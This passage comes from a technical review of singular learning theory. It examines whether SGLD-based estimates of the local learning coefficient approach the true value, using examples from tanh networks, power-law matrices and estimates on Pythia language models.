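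Another of Furman and Lau's experiments tests the estimator when small singular values aren't exactly zero. They trained deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs to reproduce a matrix with singular values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the singular values one after another, with a pause before each. At regular intervals they replaced the training labels with the network's own outputs, which made its current weights a perfect solution, and ran the estimator. The estimate went up whenever the loss went down.

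The true λ was probably the same each time. The product of the weights almost always has five nonzero singular values, some of them tiny, and Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 12.5 for any such matrix. The tiny values were below the estimator's resolution, so its estimates of λ were wrong, but they did track what the network had learned.

Furman and Lau don't claim that the estimator is accurate for nonlinear networks. They thought nobody could test this until mathematicians had derived more exact coefficients.

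### A network that learns to output zero

For one very small kind of nonlinear network, such a coefficient already existed. Vaintrob uses this network in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026) to argue that the theoretical limit can be hopelessly far away even when all of the theory's assumptions look favorable. The network has one input x, 128 hidden units and one output:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x).

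The network has 256 parameters, and its target function is zero. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the loss is the average of f(x)².

To see what the loss looks like at a given resolution, Vaintrob writes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials. There is one for each degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, scaled so that its square averages one over the inputs, and the product of any two different ones averages zero. If c_k is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree k, the loss is the sum of the c_k². He calls each term a mode. Only the odd modes appear, because tanh is an odd function.

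The modes shrink very quickly, at a rate that depends on the distance to tanh's nearest singularity in the complex plane, which is π/2. For input weights between −1 and 1, c_k² falls roughly as e^(−π√k), and Vaintrob found the predicted decay in randomly drawn networks.

Since n samples can't resolve losses much smaller than 1/n, mode k can't be detected until n reaches about e^(π√k). With n samples, only modes with k below (log n/π)² are detectable. Only the odd modes matter, and they make up half of these, so the number that matter is about (log n)²/(2π²).

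This limits how large the estimate λ̂ can be. If the input weights b are held fixed, the loss is quadratic in the output weights a. With a standard normal prior on a, which acts like a pull of strength γ = 1, each visible mode then adds at most about 1/2 to λ̂ and the invisible modes add almost nothing, so λ̂ can't be much larger than (log n)²/(4π²). The table gives values of this bound if the constant in front of the decay law is one.

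| Samples n | Visible modes | Ceiling on λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| 1 million | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 22 | 11 |
| 7 × 10²¹ | 128 | 64 |

Vaintrob took the true coefficient to be 64, which is why he concluded that no realistic amount of data could reveal it.

He conjectured that the estimate grows in proportion to (log n)², rather than just staying below a bound of that form. The free energy would then grow as (log n)³, where Watanabe's formula has λ log n. To check this, he sampled from the network at a range of inverse temperatures and plotted the estimates against the square of the logarithm of the inverse temperature. They fell on a straight line. He warned that sampling at low temperatures is finicky and that the measurement could be flawed.

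In this experiment, Vaintrob used the population loss rather than a finite data set, so n stood only for the inverse temperature. The slow growth therefore comes entirely from the shape of the loss, not from noisy data.

### The coefficient was not 64

Vaintrob argued that λ is 64 because setting all 128 output weights to zero gives the zero function whatever the input weights are. The loss can then rise in at most 128 directions, each adding 1/2 to λ. This proves that λ is at most 64, but he took it to be exactly 64 because he believed no other solution was more degenerate. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student in singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, commented that the real value is much lower. Watanabe emailed Vaintrob the same correction, and Vaintrob accepted it.

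Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, restates the exact value from earlier work. For H hidden units, with s standing for √H rounded down,

λ = (H + s² + s)/(4s + 2).

With H = 128, s is 11 and λ is 260/46, or 5.65.

The coefficient is so low because of solutions where the input weights are zero too. Near zero, tanh(bx) equals bx − (bx)³/3 + 2(bx)⁵/15 and so on. The output f therefore contains x times the sum of the a_i b_i, x³ times a multiple of the sum of the a_i b_i³, and so on through the odd powers. When the input weights are small, the sums with high powers are tiny, so the output weights only have to make the first few sums cancel. Requiring 128 input weights to be small reduces the volume of parameters near these solutions, but having fewer sums to cancel increases it by more.

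Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, turns this trade-off into a counting rule. The rule assigns the input weights, here 128, to the powers in the series for tanh (1, 3, 5 and so on), starting with the smallest. Power n needs n weights, and 2λ is the number of powers covered, including any fraction of the last one. The first 11 powers use 121 weights, and the remaining 7 cover 7/23 of the next, so 2λ is 11.30. In general the rule gives only an upper bound, but Kurumadani shows that it matches Aoyagi's exact result for tanh networks with one input.

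Both papers assume bounded inputs, while Vaintrob's inputs are normally distributed. The value should still apply, since the calculation requires only the first dozen powers of x.

The number 64 is the local coefficient at a solution where the output weights are zero and the input weights all have different, nonzero sizes. It is also the coefficient of a network that Watanabe uses for comparison, whose input weights are fixed at random and never trained. That network is a regular model, and he proves that its Bayesian prediction error approaches 64/n, compared with 5.65/n when the input weights are also trained. He concludes that singularities improve learning even in wide networks.

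But with Vaintrob's inputs, this difference appears only at very large n. The ceiling in the table holds for any input weights between −1 and 1, trained or not. At a million samples, the estimates for both networks would be below about 5, although one is regular with λ = 64 and the other is singular with λ = 5.65, so a low estimate at that scale is not evidence of a singularity.

### How much data would reveal 5.65?

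Nobody seems to have published the threshold for the corrected coefficient, so we recomputed it with Vaintrob's mode count. An estimate of 5.65 requires at least 11.3 visible modes, and the decay law gives that many at n ≈ 3 million. That is an ordinary size for a data set, but it is 12,000 samples per parameter.

This is only a rough lower limit. The decay law leaves out a constant that depends on the size of the output weights, which could change the figure by a factor of about ten. Reaching the limit also doesn't guarantee a plateau, because the modes aren't independent. A few large input weights produce most of the high modes, so shrinking those weights alone can keep several modes small at once. The estimate may therefore approach 5.65 more slowly than expected from the count.

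The amount of data needed also depends heavily on the inputs. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in Watanabe's paper, the squared coefficients shrink by a factor of about 140 from one odd mode to the next. By our estimate, seeing λ = 5.65 would then take around 10²⁴ samples with input weights between −1 and 1. Watanabe's prior allows larger input weights, which would lower the figure, but not into the millions. So the same network with the same λ may need either millions of samples or more than anyone could collect, depending only on how the inputs are distributed.

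Vaintrob replied that the correction doesn't change the fundamental issue, because the free energy still stays far below the theoretical prediction until n is very large. For wider networks this holds up. The coefficient now grows only as the square root of the width, but the number of samples needed to reveal a mode grows exponentially. Our calculation for his inputs gives:

| Hidden units | λ | Samples needed, at least | Samples per parameter |
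|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 5.65 | 3 million | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 35 million |
| 10,000 | 50 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁵ |

The logarithm of the threshold grows as the fourth root of the width, not as the square root, which the mistaken coefficient implied. With the correction, the threshold is no longer astronomical at 128 units, but it still is at 10,000 units.

Gerraty objected to another of Vaintrob's claims, that the choice of activation function (tanh in this example) affects only the details as long as it is analytic. Gerraty pointed out that in a two-layer linear network, neither the coefficient nor the amount of data needed to see it depends on the width once the hidden layer is wide enough. With one input and one output, the loss is proportional to (a₁b₁ + … + a_H b_H)², and λ is 1/2 for any number of hidden units. There is only one mode, and a handful of samples is enough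 to see it. Some networks with ReLU units also have coefficients that don't depend on width. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and added that an activation function with very few terms in its power series would behave similarly.

So his example shows that a network can be far from the limit when the activation function keeps producing new terms, each much smaller than the last. It doesn't show that every wide network is far from the limit.

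Vaintrob expects messier settings to be worse for the theory. Activation functions with kinks, such as ReLU, have modes that decay less steeply, which should make them visible sooner, but he thinks this messiness also tends to destroy exact singularities. He also argues that in deep networks, later layers can learn to correct small errors made by earlier ones, so a solution that isn't singular can look singular at any realistic n. He gives no calculation for either claim.

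He accepts that the estimate reflects a singularity in models with around 20 parameters, and in linear and shallow quadratic networks with very symmetric tasks. The deep linear tests fit the second case fairly well.

### A matrix without a gap

Linear networks can also fail if their target is less tidy. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob considers a two-layer linear network that must reproduce a given matrix as a product of two others. The Bayesian answer depends only on the target's singular values, and he says it has an exact formula, so sampling is unnecessary.

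Singular learning theory makes an interesting prediction when the target has less than full rank. The prediction is accurate when some singular values are exactly zero and the sample size n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value, called the spectral gap.

The weight matrices of real trained networks don't have such a gap. Vaintrob cites measurements in which most of the singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α between 0.3 and 0.5. He says the theory can't be rescued by treating the values below some cutoff as zero. Wherever the cutoff is placed, the values below it are too large to ignore, and those just above it are too small to count as clearly nonzero. Even the predicted growth of the free energy with n is wrong.

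We can illustrate the problem with α = 0.4 and a matrix of rank 1,000. The 100th and 101st singular values differ by only 0.4 percent, so no amount of data makes one clearly visible while the other stays clearly invisible. We call a singular value clearly visible if its square is at least ten times the resolution, and clearly invisible if its square is at most a tenth of it. The squares fall as i^(−0.8), so i must increase 316-fold to go from clearly visible to clearly invisible. If exactly the first three values are clearly visible, the fourth through about the 950th are neither.

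Vaintrob considers this the most damaging of his examples, but he left out most of the mathematics and promised a fuller account later. He also mentions two ways to rescue the theory. The singular values that don't follow the power law may be the ones that matter, and splitting one matrix into two may be a poor model of how networks learn. With enough data the theory becomes correct here too, because it then treats the matrix as having full rank. But the matrix never goes through a stable intermediate stage where it looks like it has, say, rank 100.

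### Modular addition

Vaintrob's other example is a network that learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Researchers often use this task to study grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly. He relies on a published analysis that uses mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many particles (here, neurons) with their average effect on each one.

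In this analysis, each neuron draws its input weights independently from the same distribution. The network gives approximately correct answers even if no single neuron is accurate, because the errors of many neurons average out. To a first approximation, the free energy is that of a system with a fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron. The predictions agreed with experiments that approximated Bayesian learning.

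The analysis also implies a value for the estimate, given by an integral over the distribution of neurons. This value generally isn't rational, whereas the local learning coefficient always is, so the two generally differ. An experiment couldn't use rationality to tell them apart, because every measured number is close to a rational one. The more important difference is that the value depends on the whole population of neurons and isn't dominated by a basin around a singular solution. Vaintrob says that this description holds as long as n is below some exponential function of the number of neurons. Watanabe's theorem would describe the estimate only at larger n.

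This example belongs with the others because many slightly different arrangements of the neurons contribute, and no small set of directions is clearly separate from the rest. It does not, however, have a list of modes or singular values to search for a gap.

### What a gap does to the estimate

A simplified case shows how much a gap in curvature between curved and flat directions matters. In a network with 1,000 directions and a localization strength of γ = 1, a direction counts fully only if nβ times its curvature is well above 1. Suppose first that 100 directions have curvature 1 and the other 900 are exactly flat, so λ is 50. At nβ = 100, which is a tenth of a sample per parameter, the estimate is 49.5, already within 1% of λ. At nβ = 1 million, it is 50.

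If the 1,000 curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 10⁻¹², the estimate is about 83 at nβ = 100 and about 250 at nβ = 10⁶. It rises by roughly 42 with every tenfold increase in nβ until nβ passes 10¹², then levels off near the true value of 500. A measurement at a single temperature would give a stable number, with no sign that it depended on the temperature.

Deep linear networks with exact low-rank targets resemble the first case, which is why they succeed with so few examples. The tanh network and the power-law matrix resemble the second. When a network's coefficient is unknown, the practical check is to repeat the estimate at several temperatures and look for a plateau. Researchers have tried this on only one language model, the billion-parameter Pythia-1B, and found no plateau. A plateau would not prove that the estimate equals λ, because a second group of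 much smaller curvatures could lie below the range tested. The earlier example, w⁴ + 0.001w², has such a false plateau.

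## What does the estimator return at the settings used on language models?

In the published experiments on language models, nβ is usually between 10 and 30, regardless of how much text the model was trained on. If the loss near the trained parameters is roughly quadratic, the estimate at those values mostly counts sharply curved directions, which may be a small part of what λ counts.

### The n in the estimate

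Chen and Murfet report using nβ = 10, a localization strength γ of 300, chains of 100 steps, and a step size of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ in recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B. With Watanabe's β = 1/log n, nβ is n/log n, which equals 10 when n is about 36. Pythia-6.9B was trained on about 146 million contexts, for which nβ would be about 7.8 million.

The sampled distribution and the final formula depend on n and β only through their product, nβ, so β effectively multiplies the size of the data set. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* that setting β = 2 is like updating twice on every example. Their loss is an average over tokens, so nβ = 20 gives the data about as much weight as 20 tokens would have in ordinary Bayesian learning.

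They also varied the amount of data directly, in a transformer with 50,000 parameters that learns to continue series of points from random linear functions. They held nβ fixed and drew the sampler's batches from sets of between 1,024 and about 524,000 examples. The estimates hardly changed beyond a fairly small set size. More data brings L_n closer to L, but it doesn't help the sampler resolve smaller differences in loss. So at a small fixed nβ, the sampler's limited resolution is still a concern, even though the possible difference between L_n and L mostly isn't.

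The table compares these settings with those of the deep linear tests and of *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which estimated coefficients for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. "Matching n" is the number of examples for which β = 1/log n would give the same nβ.

| Network | nβ | Matching n | γ | γ/nβ | Step size | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
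| Deep linear, 100 million parameters (Lau and colleagues) | 72,000 | 1 million | 1 | 0.000014 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 |
| Regression transformer, 50,000 parameters (Hoogland and colleagues) | 66.7 | 400 | 13.3 | 0.2 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,000 |
| Two-layer language model, 3 million parameters (Hoogland and colleagues) | 21.7 | 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 10⁻³ | 200 |
| Pythia-6.9B (Urdshals and colleagues) | 30 | 150 | 300 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁶, adaptive | 100 |
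| Pythia-6.9B (Chen and Murfet) | 10 | 36 | 300 | 30 | 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ | 100 |

Lau and colleagues had earlier measured a similar two-layer language model using the same γ, step size and chain length. They trained it on about 5 billion tokens but set β to 1/log 100, where 100 was the batch size.

The ratio γ/nβ is the curvature at which the pull towards w* and the loss are equally strong. It is about two million times larger in the last row than in the first, so the accurate results on deep linear networks come from a very different regime.

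### Why nβ is so small

Hoogland and colleagues chose a small nβ because the sampler works poorly at large values. As nβ grows, the step size has to shrink to keep the updates stable. The noise in the batch gradients then becomes much larger than the noise the sampler adds on purpose, so each step needs a larger batch, and the chain needs more steps to explore.

A rough calculation for plain SGLD shows how severe this would be for Pythia-6.9B. In a direction of curvature μ, the updates diverge if the step size η exceeds 4/(γ + nβμ). Chen and Murfet found no published curvatures for large transformers, but they cite a maximum of 150 for an image classifier with 270,000 parameters. With that curvature and nβ = 7.8 million, η would have to stay below 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. At γ = 300, the sampler would then need about two million steps to settle in the nearly flat directions. Urdshals and colleagues needed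 about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU to run four chains of 100 steps. At that speed, one chain of two million steps would take about two years.

The batch size m would also have to grow. The ratio of batch noise to deliberate noise is η(nβ)²s²/(4m), where s² is the variance of a single example's gradient in some direction. Since η must shrink in proportion to 1/(nβ), this ratio grows in proportion to nβ with m fixed.

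In small networks, β = 1/log n is practical. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD, using batches of 32, with a standard sampler that uses the full data set at every step. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two gave similar estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

For language models, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to m/log m instead of n/log n, where m is the batch size. A batch size of 100 gives the 21.7 they report. Their regression transformer doesn't follow this rule. Its batch size of 1,024 would give 148, but they list 66.7. That value probably came from their grid search over sampler settings, because it makes ηnβ/2, the factor multiplying the gradient, exactly 0.01.

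Urdshals and colleagues explain their choice differently. They call 1/log n the only principled value of β, but say it was "too small for stable estimation" in their experiments. This makes sense if n is their batch size of 32, because n/log n is then 9.2, less than the nβ of 30 they used. If n is the size of the training set, 1/log n would be far larger than the β they used.

### A soft count of curved directions

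If the loss near w* is exactly quadratic, the contributions of the separate directions simply add up. With curvature μ_i in direction i, the samples have variance 1/(γ + nβμ_i) there and raise the loss by μ_i/2 times that variance on average, so

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμ_i / (γ + nβμ_i).

David MacKay called this sum, which is twice λ̂, the effective number of parameters in his work on Bayesian neural networks in the early 1990s.

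At nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a direction with a curvature of 30 contributes half its full value to the estimate. A direction contributes 91 percent of that value at a curvature of 300, 9 percent at 3, and 1 percent at 0.3.

Many barely curved directions can add up to the same estimate as a few sharply curved ones. In a network with 6.9 billion parameters, at the settings of Urdshals and colleagues, if every direction had a curvature of one millionth, λ would be 3.45 billion and the estimate would be 345. If 690 directions were very sharply curved and all the others exactly flat, λ and the estimate would both be 345. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and list these unrealistic values among the main problems with current practice. In the quadratic picture, we can infer very little about λ from such estimates.

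When all the curvatures are far below γ/(nβ), the formula reduces to nβ/(2γ) times their sum. This sum is the trace of the Hessian, an older measure of sharpness that the local learning coefficient was meant to improve on. Lau and colleagues point out that the estimator would reduce to a multiple of the trace if the samples followed a Gaussian of fixed width around w*, but they argue that the posterior of a singular model is far from Gaussian. However, wherever the pull toward w* dominates, the samples are nearly Gaussian whatever the shape of the loss.

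There is some evidence that the estimates contain more than the trace. Hoogland and colleagues found that their estimates showed clear stages of training, while Hessian statistics didn't. But this was in the regression transformer, where γ/nβ is only 0.2, so it may not carry over to Pythia, where that ratio is 10 or 30.

A strong pull also keeps the estimator from detecting the degeneracy that a Hessian misses. A direction in which the loss rises as cx⁴ should contribute 1/4. At nβ = 10 and γ = 300, it contributes about 0.0003 if c is 1, and it reaches half the correct value only if c is about 1,800. The pull keeps x within roughly 0.06 of its trained value, where x⁴ is about 0.00001, so in practice the estimator would treat most such directions as flat.

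Unlike λ, the soft count depends on the scale of the weights. Before estimating, Urdshals and colleagues fold each layer-norm weight, which rescales a layer's input, into the next layer. Folding leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but if it doubles a weight, the curvature in that weight's direction falls by a factor of four while γ stays the same. At nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a direction with a curvature of 30 before folding would then count 20 percent instead of 50 percent.

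Chen and Murfet prove a theorem about when small patterns in the data have little effect on the estimate. One of its conditions is that the curvature stays below γ/nβ throughout the region the sampler visits. At their Pythia settings this limit is 30, so wherever the theorem applies, every direction counts for less than half its full weight. They suggest that halving nβ and doubling γ would be feasible and would bring the condition closer to the curvatures seen in image classifiers. This would raise the limit to 120 but also move the estimate further from λ.

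### Does the chain run long enough?

The soft count assumes that the sampler has reached its stationary distribution. In a direction of curvature μ, each SGLD step multiplies the displacement by 1 − η(γ + nβμ)/2 and then adds noise. The influence of the starting point therefore decays over about 2/(η(γ + nβμ)) steps, or 2/(ηγ) if the direction is nearly flat. For the Pythia settings of Chen and Murfet, the decay in nearly flat directions takes about 67 steps at the larger step size and 670 at the smaller one, while the chain is 100 steps long.

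The loss depends on the squared displacement, which settles twice as fast as the displacement itself, but their formula averages over the whole chain, including the early steps. By this calculation, a nearly flat direction reaches 68 percent of its value in the quadratic formula at the larger step size and only 14 percent at the smaller one. Sharper directions settle sooner. The curvature at which a direction counts half rises from 30 to about 42 at the larger step size and about 180 at the smaller, so stopping early has much the same effect as a stronger pull. Running more chains reduces the random error but not this bias, because every chain starts at w*.

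The smaller experiments look better in this respect. For the two-layer language model, the forgetting time is 20 steps in a chain of 200. For the regression transformer, it is 500 steps in a chain of 5,000, of which Hoogland and colleagues discard the first 1,000. (Their printed update has γ/2 where the distribution calls for γ. If their code does the same, the pull is half as strong and these times double.)

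The same arithmetic would give a settling time of 2,200 steps for Urdshals and colleagues, but they used a preconditioned sampler. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so parameters with small gradients take larger steps. Gradients of individual weights in a large network tend to be small, so the chain probably settles in far fewer than 2,200 steps, though the published step size alone isn't enough to calculate how many.

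Preconditioning doesn't remove the effect of a strong pull. If the preconditioner is fixed and rescales the gradient, the pull and the noise consistently, it changes how quickly the sampler converges but not the distribution it converges to, so the quadratic formula still holds for a long chain. An adaptive preconditioner keeps changing during sampling, so it needs a further correction to sample from exactly the same distribution.

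### How far above the minimum are the samples?

All these calculations assume a quadratic loss, and the published estimates suggest that this is a poor approximation. The average rise in loss is λ̂/nβ, so at nβ = 30 an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' loss per token is on average 3.3 higher than the trained network's. The geometric mean of the probability they give the correct next token is therefore about 28 times lower.

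Hoogland and colleagues provide enough figures for a similar check. The estimate rose by about 58 over the training of their two-layer language model. At nβ = 21.7, this means the gap in loss between the samples and the trained network grew by 2.7 per token. Training lowered the test loss by 4.5. Unless the estimate was negative at the start, the samples' loss at the end of training exceeded the network's by more than half of that reduction.

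A quadratic fitted at w* is unlikely to describe the loss that far up. The volume law also applies in the limit of zero tolerance, whereas a tolerance of several units of loss per token includes networks that have lost much of what they learned. The soft count is therefore best read as a guide to which settings matter, not as a prediction of the sampler's output.

### Does Watanabe's theorem cover a fixed nβ?

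Chen and Murfet justify using temperatures other than 1/log n by citing Watanabe's theorem, which allows β = β₀/log n for any constant β₀. Then nβ = β₀n/log n grows without bound as n increases, so every curved direction eventually contributes its full amount to the estimate.

If nβ stays at 10, β₀ must equal 10 log n/n. This is about 1 at n = 36, 0.001 at 100,000 examples, and one millionth at Pythia's 146 million contexts. Because β₀ goes to zero as n grows, the theorem doesn't apply. Writing the β of a single experiment as β₀/log n for some β₀ doesn't help, because the theorem gives no bound on how large n must be for a given β₀.

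If nβ is held fixed as n grows, the estimate converges to a limit that is generally not λ. As L_n approaches L, the estimate approaches the value that L would give at nβ = 10. For a quadratic loss, this value is the soft count, with its halfway point still at a curvature of 30.

Later theory still requires nβ to grow. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends Watanabe's results to agents that learn from rewards. It holds β constant, so nβ increases in proportion to n.

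How close a measurement comes to the limit therefore depends on nβ, γ and the shape of the loss. Kimi K2 was trained on 15 tokens per parameter and Qwen3-0.6B on 60,000, but if both were measured at nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a direction with a given curvature would contribute equally to both estimates. Further training can change the estimate by changing the curvatures, but it doesn't make the sampler more sensitive to small ones. At γ = 300, nβ would have to be 300 million for a direction with a curvature of one millionth to contribute half as much as it would in the limit.

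## Can the estimates be justified without the limit?

Even if the published estimates are far from λ, they could be sound measurements of something else. Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet argue that the estimator describes the loss on a simplified version of the training text that keeps only the stronger patterns. Dmitry Vaintrob and others treat the estimate as a thermodynamic quantity that, like a material's heat capacity, has a meaning at every temperature.

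### Patterns in text as modes

Chen and Murfet start from a table of conditional probabilities, with a column for each context x and a row for each continuation y. They weight each column by the square root of the context's frequency and apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns called modes. Each mode links a group of contexts to a group of continuations, and its singular value measures its strength. (These are modes of the data. The Hermite modes of the tanh network were components of the function that the network computed.)

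Chen and Murfet call the simplest mode an absolute bigram. If "Kong" always follows "Hong" and never follows anything else, the pair forms a mode by itself, and its singular value is the square root of its frequency. That is 0.01 for a pair that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and 0.0001 for one that occurs once in 100 million. They found messier modes in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, such as ones in which a comma follows words like "Additionally" and "Similarly", and "to" follows "in order" and "in response".

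To simplify the data, they rank the modes by strength and drop those below a cutoff. The remaining sum can contain negative "probabilities", so they use the valid probability distribution built from the remaining modes that is closest to the original, and call it the effective true distribution.

Taken literally, this definition fails for the bigram itself. Everything in the table about what follows "Hong" belongs to that one mode, so removing the mode leaves the column empty, and no actual probability distribution satisfies the definition. The problem looks fixable, for example by filling the column with overall token frequencies, because the theorem that follows holds for any two distributions that satisfy its conditions.

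### A bound on the gap between two estimates

L is the population loss on the true distribution, and L′ is the loss on the truncated one. The theorem requires two conditions to hold at every point the sampler visits.

- Gradient-insensitivity: the gradients of L and L′ differ by a vector shorter than some constant A.
- Log-probability-insensitivity: L and L′ themselves differ by less than some constant B.

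Now run two SGLD chains from the same starting point with the same added noise, one using gradients from the true distribution and the other using gradients from the truncated one. Let M be the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance in parameter space (its Lipschitz constant), and let Q be the same kind of bound for the loss. With a constant step size and enough data, Chen and Murfet's Theorem 7.4 says that with high probability the two estimates differ by less than about

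nβQA / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβB.

The first term comes from the chains drifting apart. At each step their gradients can differ by A, and curvature can amplify any separation at a rate proportional to nβM. The pull towards w* brings both chains back at a rate proportional to γ. If γ is larger than nβM, the separation never exceeds A/(γ/nβ − M). Multiplying this distance by Q gives a difference in loss, and multiplying that by nβ gives a difference between estimates. The second term arises because the two losses can differ even at the same parameters.

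Chen and Murfet report using Q = 10 and M = 20 for Pythia-6.9B, so the bound is 10A + 20B. If A were 0.5 and B were 0.25, the two estimates would differ by at most 10, which is small compared with estimates in the hundreds.

### Do the conditions hold?

At those settings, M must be below γ/nβ = 30. Chen and Murfet cite a small image classifier (a ResNet) with a maximum curvature of 150, which is above even the limit of 120 that their suggested change of settings would give. They accept that the condition would be unrealistic if M were orders of magnitude larger in transformers.

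However, the proof treats all curvature as if it drove the chains apart, when only downward curvature does. Where the loss curves upward, the gradient brings the two chains together. By our calculation, the same argument works if downward curvature is at most 30 in every direction and the step size is small enough for the sharpest upward curvature. The theorem as stated does not apply to the ResNet, whose curvature reaches 150, but that curvature is upward, so the conclusion may still hold. Chen and Murfet give no figure for downward curvature, and the bound would have to hold at all the parameters the sampler visits, not only at w*.

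They take Q to be below 10 because gradient norms stayed below 10, apart from rare spikes, in one training run of 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. But those gradients come from parameters along the training path, and the sampler visits parameters with much higher loss, where gradients may be larger.

Nobody has measured A or B, and Chen and Murfet offer only plausibility arguments that they are small. They argue that a network with no capacity left for memorizing more bigrams should have little gradient towards learning them, and that networks tend to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. For B, they assume that all the dropped modes are absolute bigrams and use the fact that any particular long sequence is very rare. On pessimistic assumptions about how repetitive text is, they conclude that the condition is mild for next-token prediction with contexts longer than about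 33 tokens, but their worked examples of real modes use contexts of at most three tokens.

The proof also needs batches large enough that every batch gradient is accurate throughout the region. For a chain of 100 steps, the bound on the chance of failure is 5,050 times the chance for a single batch, so keeping the bound below 5 percent requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per batch. Practitioners use much smaller batches than this suggests, such as 32. Chen and Murfet call this a weakness of their treatment. They expect the noise to average out over many steps, but the proof doesn't use that.

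### A minimum of a different loss

The mode theory could help with a problem that the limit does not address. λ is defined at a local minimum of the population loss, and a language model's parameters are probably not at one, especially in the middle of training. Hoogland and colleagues were surprised that the estimator worked at all, and speculated that it was measuring some other loss for which the parameters were at a critical point.

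L′ is a candidate for that other loss. Suppose a network has learned common grammar but not yet that "Kong" follows "Hong". The true loss still slopes downward towards learning the pair, so the current parameters aren't a minimum. If truncation removes the pair from the data, it also removes that slope. Chen and Murfet say only that a trained parameter is more likely to be a minimum of L′ than of L, and that they haven't fully resolved the question.

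Their conditions do imply a test. The gradient of L′ is zero at a minimum of L′, so the norm of the gradient of L must be less than A there. With A = 0.5, as in the example above, a checkpoint fails if the norm of its full gradient is above 0.5. Passing would not be conclusive, because the gradient is also zero at a saddle.

Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem only compares two estimates and doesn't show how close either is to a true coefficient. The estimates for L and L′ each need a large nβ to approach their own λ, but the theorem stops applying as nβ grows if γ stays fixed. Watanabe's formula gives nβ = 7.8 million for Pythia's training contexts. At that value, with γ = 300, the theorem would require M to be below 0.00004.

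When a reader raised the mode theory with him, Vaintrob said he liked the paper but that it didn't address his objection. He thinks it simplifies the training signal but still explains the estimate by the geometry of the loss landscape, whereas his objection is about having very many parameters. His tanh network supports him. Its target is always zero, so the data contain no weak patterns to drop and the weak modes come from the network, yet the estimate still stays below λ until n is very large.

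### Which patterns does a given nβ include?

Both terms of the bound grow with nβ. The same guarantee at a larger nβ requires smaller A and B, so the truncated distribution has to keep more modes. Chen and Murfet therefore describe the inverse temperature as a control on resolution. Raising it brings rarer patterns into the estimate.

If a bigram makes up one token in 10,000, and replacing it changes the average log-probability in its context by at most 10, then replacing it changes the loss by at most 0.001. The second term of the bound is then negligible at nβ = 10, where it is 0.02, but it grows to 20 at nβ = 10,000. Many rare patterns together can still matter at low resolution. A thousand such bigrams would make up a tenth of the text, and replacing them all could change the loss by as much as 1, which would make the second term 20 even at nβ = 10.

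There may be no natural place for the cutoff. If bigram frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the i-th most common bigram has a frequency proportional to 1/i, their singular values fall as i^(−0.5). This is a power law without a gap, like the matrices that Vaintrob considers very damaging for singular learning theory. The effective distribution would then change gradually with nβ, and no single version would be the one the network "really" learned.

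### Sample size as inverse temperature

The thermodynamic reading starts from a formal match between Bayesian inference and statistical physics. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) pairs the loss with energy, the prior with the density of physical states, and the number of samples N with inverse temperature. As N grows, the posterior narrows from many plausible parameter settings to those near the best ones, as a cooling system goes from occupying many states to settling near its lowest energy.

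In physics, heat capacity is the rate at which energy rises with temperature. LaMont and Wiggins define its counterpart, the learning capacity, as C = −N² dU/dN, where U is the expected loss on a new example after learning from N examples. A regular model with K parameters has a learning capacity of K/2 when N is large. This corresponds to the equipartition theorem, by which each simple degree of freedom has the same share of thermal energy. For a singular model, the large-N value is λ.

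Away from the limit, C can differ from λ without being wrong. In one of their examples, the data come from a normal distribution with variance 15, and each coordinate of its unknown mean must be a whole number. With far fewer than 15 samples, neighbouring whole numbers fit the data about equally well, and each coordinate contributes 1/2 to C, just as a continuous parameter would. With far more than 15, only one value remains plausible, and the contribution falls to zero. The fixed-dimension limit gives zero, but 1/2 correctly describes the remaining uncertainty at small N.

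A prior can also freeze out a parameter. If the prior carries as much information as N₀ samples, a normally distributed parameter contributes ½/(1 + N₀/N)² to C. LaMont and Wiggins studied a mixture of two exponential distributions, which has three free parameters. At N = 100, C was 1.5 at an ordinary point and 0.61 at a singular one, where only one parameter affects the predictions, so 100 samples were enough to detect this singularity.

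### Is λ̂ a heat capacity?

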